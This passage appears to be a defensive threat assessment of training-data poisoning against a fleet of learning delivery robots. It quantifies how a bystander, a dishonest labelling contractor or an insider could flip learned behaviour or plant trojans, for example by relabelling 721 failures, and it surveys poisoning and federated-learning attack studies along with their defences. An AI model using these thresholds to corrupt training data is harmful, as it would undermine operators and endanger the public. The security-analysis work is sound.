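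| Voting (*COPA*) | From nothing in Highway to 38% of the score in Breakout | Errors that appear in all parts of the data | Two games and a driving simulator |
| Noise in training (Liu and colleagues) | 6% to 14% in Half-Cheetah; up to 74% in Breakout | Changes to too many recordings, however small | Two games and a simulated runner |
| Reasoning back from the attack (Banihashem and colleagues) | A mixture of good and bad actions if the guess is too high | A larger margin, or noise | Small simulated tasks |
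| Stricter definition of success | Fewer successes to learn from | Labels that ignore the rule | Calculation |
| Label audit | Staff time and delay, but no loss of performance | Staged scenes, altered videos, dishonest reviewers | Calculation; Luo and colleagues corrected false labels for physical robots, but with no attacker |

The last two methods work with any learner, so a developer can introduce them first and add voting or noise later if there is enough data to make up for the lost performance. Neither replaces the search for hidden triggers, because a trojan can be planted with very few false rewards. If 0.003% of steps were poisoned, as in BadRL, 300 random checks of individual rewards would have less than a 1% chance of finding a false one.

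## A worked assessment of a robot fleet that learns in public buildings

Suppose a company runs 96 delivery robots in office lobbies and wants to know how easily someone could corrupt what they learn. Its fleet is the same size as the one in *Learning from Fleet Experience* and, like the fleet of Wang and colleagues, learns from one success label per attempt.

### The assumptions

- Each of 96 buildings has one robot, which makes 50 deliveries per working day from the front desk to a wall of lockers. A delivery takes two minutes, or 1,200 steps at ten steps a second.
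- Every night, the company trains one shared policy on the recordings from the last 20 working days. That makes 96,000 attempts, 1,000 from each robot, and they all count equally.
- Four workers at an outside contractor issue the success labels. They watch the last 20 seconds of each video, so a day's 4,800 clips take each of them about 6.7 hours.
- Where a robot has two ways of doing something, it picks the one with the higher recorded success rate and tries the other 5% of the time. The better way succeeds 95% of the time and the other 80%, so the fleet fails in about 276 deliveries a day.
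- Nobody rechecks the labels, and the robots' own software is intact.

A real policy is a deep network that doesn't store such a table of success rates, so the numbers below give only the rough scale of an attack.

### One person near one robot

One robot supplies 1/96 of the attempts, or about 1%. Someone who interferes with a tenth of that robot's runs affects about 0.1% of all attempts. In a fleet of 16 robots, one robot would supply 6.25% of the attempts, and the same interference would affect about 0.6%.

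These shares can be misleading, because the robot's choice between two options depends only on the attempts that involve them. All 96 robots put parcels into lockers, so a person near one robot affects at most about 1% of the evidence about lockers. If only six buildings have a revolving door, the person affects up to a sixth of the evidence about revolving doors. If only one robot uses a certain corridor, the person may control all the evidence about it. Wang and colleagues favour pooling partly because a single robot meets only a small part of the situations a fleet meets, but that also means the data on some situations comes from only one robot.

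The table shows the largest gap in success rates that the person could reverse by making the better option fail. It assumes that all the robots meet the situation equally often.

| Robots that meet the situation | Share affected if every run at one robot fails | Largest gap reversed | Share affected if a tenth of its runs fail | Largest gap reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.0% | 1.0 point | 0.1% | 0.1 points |
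| 16 | 6.25% | 5.9 points | 0.6% | 0.6 points |
| 6 | 16.7% | 15.8 points | 1.7% | 1.6 points |
| 1 | 100% | 95 points | 10% | 9.5 points |

The gap in this fleet is 15 points, so the attack can work only if six or fewer robots share the situation. Interfering with a tenth of the runs isn't enough even in a corridor that only one robot uses. The bottom row also applies only if the policy can recognise that corridor from its camera images and learn about it separately. Otherwise, the top row applies.

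Suppose it does learn separately, and the robot drives down the corridor 20 times a day. A person who blocks every run must block 64 to lower the recorded success rate from 95% to just under 80%, which happens on the fourth day. After that night's update, the robot takes the other route, and the person can leave. The robot now tries the corridor only about once a day. Each night the oldest day drops out of the training data, starting with the successful runs from before the attack, so the recorded rate keeps falling, to about 32%. The robot avoids the corridor for 19 working days after the person has gone.

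Helping the robot on the other route takes less work at first. The robot tries that route about once a day, so the training data contain 20 such runs, about four of which fail. A person who rescues the robot all four times gives the route a perfect record, which beats the corridor's 95%. The robot then takes the route 20 times a day, and the person has to rescue it about three times a day to keep it on that route. Even without interference, the worse route would succeed in all 20 runs about 1% of the time, which is another reason to collect more runs before a robot adopts a rarely tried option.

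The blocking would be hard to see in the fleet's total. A fully blocked day adds 19 failures to the usual 276, which already varies by about 16 from day to day. But the corridor's own count would rise from one failure a day to 20.

A learner that uses failures only to choose which successes to practise, like the one in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, might respond in the opposite way. Blocking the corridor would probably make its policy rehearse its successful runs there, which is not what the attacker wants.

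### Why published trojan rates are a poor yardstick

BadRL planted a trojan by poisoning 0.003% of the training steps, and TrojDRL used 0.025%. A bystander's 1% measures something different, so although it is much larger, it may not be enough.

The published poisoning rates are percentages of training steps. At BadRL's rate of 0.003%, an attacker would poison about 3,500 of the roughly 115 million steps in this fleet's training data, which is fewer than three deliveries contain. A bystander who disrupts three deliveries would affect more steps than that, but would influence at most three labels.

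The attackers in those studies also controlled the images and rewards, and in some versions the actions. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) calls an attack "weak" if it changes only data such as observations and rewards, and "strong" if it can also change actions. Someone standing in a lobby has less power than even the weak attacker, who can write false values directly into the data.

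An insider with access to the logs does have that power. SleeperNets, which edits finished recordings, was limited to editing 0.005% to 0.5% of steps, depending on the task. Here, that would equal the steps in about 5 to 480 deliveries. However, the attack puts rewards in the middle of an attempt, where this fleet's rewards are always 0, so an automatic check for misplaced rewards would catch it. It's unclear whether an insider could plant a trojan using only altered images and one label per attempt.

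### Comparing the bystander, the contractor and the insider

| | Bystander | Labelling contractor | Insider with log access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | Events in one building | Labels on new clips from every building | Any stored label or recording |
| For how long | Until staff step in | For the length of the contract, but only as new clips arrive | One night may be enough |
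| Behaviours within reach | Local habits, such as avoiding a corridor | Fleet-wide habits that show in the last 20 seconds of a clip | Any behaviour in the recordings, and possibly a trojan |

Suppose the contractor wants the robots to drop parcels into the lockers instead of sliding them in. Sliding succeeds 95% of the time and dropping 80%. The training data contain 4,800 drops, of which 960 failed, so relabelling 721 of those failures as successes would make dropping appear more reliable than sliding. That is 0.75% of all labels. About 48 drops fail each day, so the workers would need 16 days to produce 721 false successes, even if they mislabelled every failed drop.

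One dishonest worker out of four can't do this alone, because that worker sees only a quarter of the failed drops and can raise the recorded success rate for dropping to 85% at most. The worker could instead mark successful slides as failures, which would take 13,681 false labels. That worker's clips would then show a success rate of about 35% for sliding, compared with 95% in the other workers' clips.

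If all four workers take part, real failures rise from 276 to about 924 a day once the robots prefer dropping. The company may not see this in the labels, but people whose parcels are missing will complain.

A behaviour that works almost as well is easier to teach and harder to notice. If dropping succeeded 94% of the time, 49 false labels would be enough, and one worker could produce them within three weeks. Dropping might still damage the parcels' contents, and the success label doesn't measure that damage. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* finds a similar pattern in a simple model of training on human preferences, where the minimum number of reversed labels grows in proportion to how strongly the honest data push the learner away from the target policy. A target close to the honest policy is usually easier to reach, but not always, because the attacker can reverse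 only labels that already exist.

The insider can change all 721 labels in one night, without waiting for new clips. Redirecting the robot in the single corridor takes only four false successes on the other route, or 61 false failures in the corridor.

A smaller fleet makes the first two attackers stronger. With 16 robots, one worker could label all of a day's clips in about four and a half hours. That worker could promote dropping without help, using 121 false labels. The insider could already reach everything, but would have fewer labels to change.

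### If the robots sent updates instead of recordings

The company might prefer to keep its lobby videos inside the buildings. In federated reinforcement learning, each robot trains a copy of the policy on its own experience and sends only the resulting changes, called an update, to a server, which combines the updates, often by averaging them. This removes the central log and the outside workers, but each robot needs its own source of labels. The company can no longer compare labels with video at the server, and someone who takes over a robot can send any update they like.

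Ma and colleagues tested an attacker who falsifies the rewards of one participant in simulated balancing and walking tasks. With a small limit on the changes, one attacker could spoil the learning of a group of three or four. When they enlarged the group from four to 100 in the pole-balancing task, the same proportion of attackers still succeeded. A larger fleet therefore doesn't reduce the share of robots an attacker needs, so the number needed rises. If a quarter is enough, an attacker would need 24 of the 96.

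With a limit 100 times as large, a single attacker spoiled a group of at least 100. But the limit applies to the Euclidean size of the changes behind one local update, so with labels of 0 and 1, an attacker would need 10,000 false labels in a single update to reach it. Each robot in this fleet gets 50 labels a day.

An attacker who controls the updates themselves can do more damage. In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) let nine of 30 participants send updates designed to turn the combined update away from the direction it would have taken without the attack. Even with a combining rule built to resist attacks, the score for balancing a pole fell from 500 to 101.4. It fell to 242.6 when the attacker could see only those nine participants' updates.

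Like *COPA*, their defence uses voting, with one policy for each of five groups of participants, and it restored the score to 500. The mathematical guarantee is much narrower, since a unanimous vote of five is certain to withstand only two malicious participants. The rest of the protection came from the combining rule inside each group, and groups that used plain averaging remained vulnerable. A vote of four to one would be safe from one compromised robot among the 96. But in a corridor that only one building has, four of the five policies would have no experience, so voting would probably suppress useful local learning along with the poisoning.

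Fang and colleagues leave out attackers who manipulate the surroundings or the rewards, because they consider such manipulation often impractical. Ma and colleagues disagree and give the example of someone who buys a participating device and feeds its sensors false signals. Ma and colleagues are more convincing for robots in public lobbies, because anyone can walk up and change what the robot encounters.

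Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated ten vehicles, two of them controlled by attackers who knew everything about the system. With plain averaging of the vehicles' updates, the share of driving scenarios without a collision fell from 100% to between 8% and 15% in all eight main attacks. The researchers' defence, SecApp, discards updates that differ too much from the majority or from earlier rounds. It kept the rate at 100%, even with four malicious vehicles.

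SecApp depends on a well-chosen filter setting. Under one attack, the rate was 100% at one setting and below 25% at the other four tested. A robot in an unusual building might also send a legitimate update that looks suspicious, and the filter could then discard what the robot had learned.

These attacks mostly aimed to ruin performance. *Navigation as Attackers Wish?* (2022) describes a less noticeable trojan attack on a federated agent that follows navigation instructions. The attack made the agent much more likely to go wherever the trigger appeared but barely changed its ordinary performance. For a delivery robot, the trigger could be a sign that draws it to the wrong place.

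### Incidents so far

A brief search of news reports in late 2026 found no case of someone deliberately corrupting what a deployed robot had learned. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because the search didn't cover incident databases and a company might never discover or report such an attack.

People block delivery robots for reasons other than poisoning their training. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports on a 78-year-old in Philadelphia who repeatedly stood in front of the robots and intends to continue after her arrest. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes her peaceful protest against the robots' presence in her neighbourhood. The case shows that one person may interfere repeatedly, and that doing so openly attracts attention. If a company trains its robots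 on interrupted deliveries, a protest like this could also change what they learn without anyone intending it.

### Verdicts

The bystander poses a real threat to route choices in a single corridor but little threat to the fleet as a whole. This assessment depends most on how far the policy learns each building separately. To measure that, the company can have staff block the corridor 64 times, add the recordings to a copy of the training data and retrain the policy on it. It should then compare the retrained policy's route choices with the current policy's, both in that corridor and in the other 95 buildings.

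The labelling contractor is a serious threat if its workers act together or a manager directs them. One worker can probably teach the robots only behaviours that succeed almost as often as the best one. Both conclusions assume that the company has no other record of which deliveries succeeded. A second contractor should relabel a random sample of clips for each worker and each way of doing the task, and the company should compare the results with recipients' complaints. Relabelling twenty clips of dropping would probably expose the attack that used 721 false labels, but exposing the attack that used 49 would take about 300 clips.

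The insider is the most dangerous of the three, because four changed labels could redirect one robot and 721 could change the whole fleet. This assumes the insider can edit the nightly training data without leaving a trace. The company can test this by asking an authorised employee to change four labels in a copy of the system and seeing whether anyone notices before the next update. If nobody does, the company should store a second copy of each label where the insider can't edit it, as soon as the contractor issues the label, and compare the copies every night before training.
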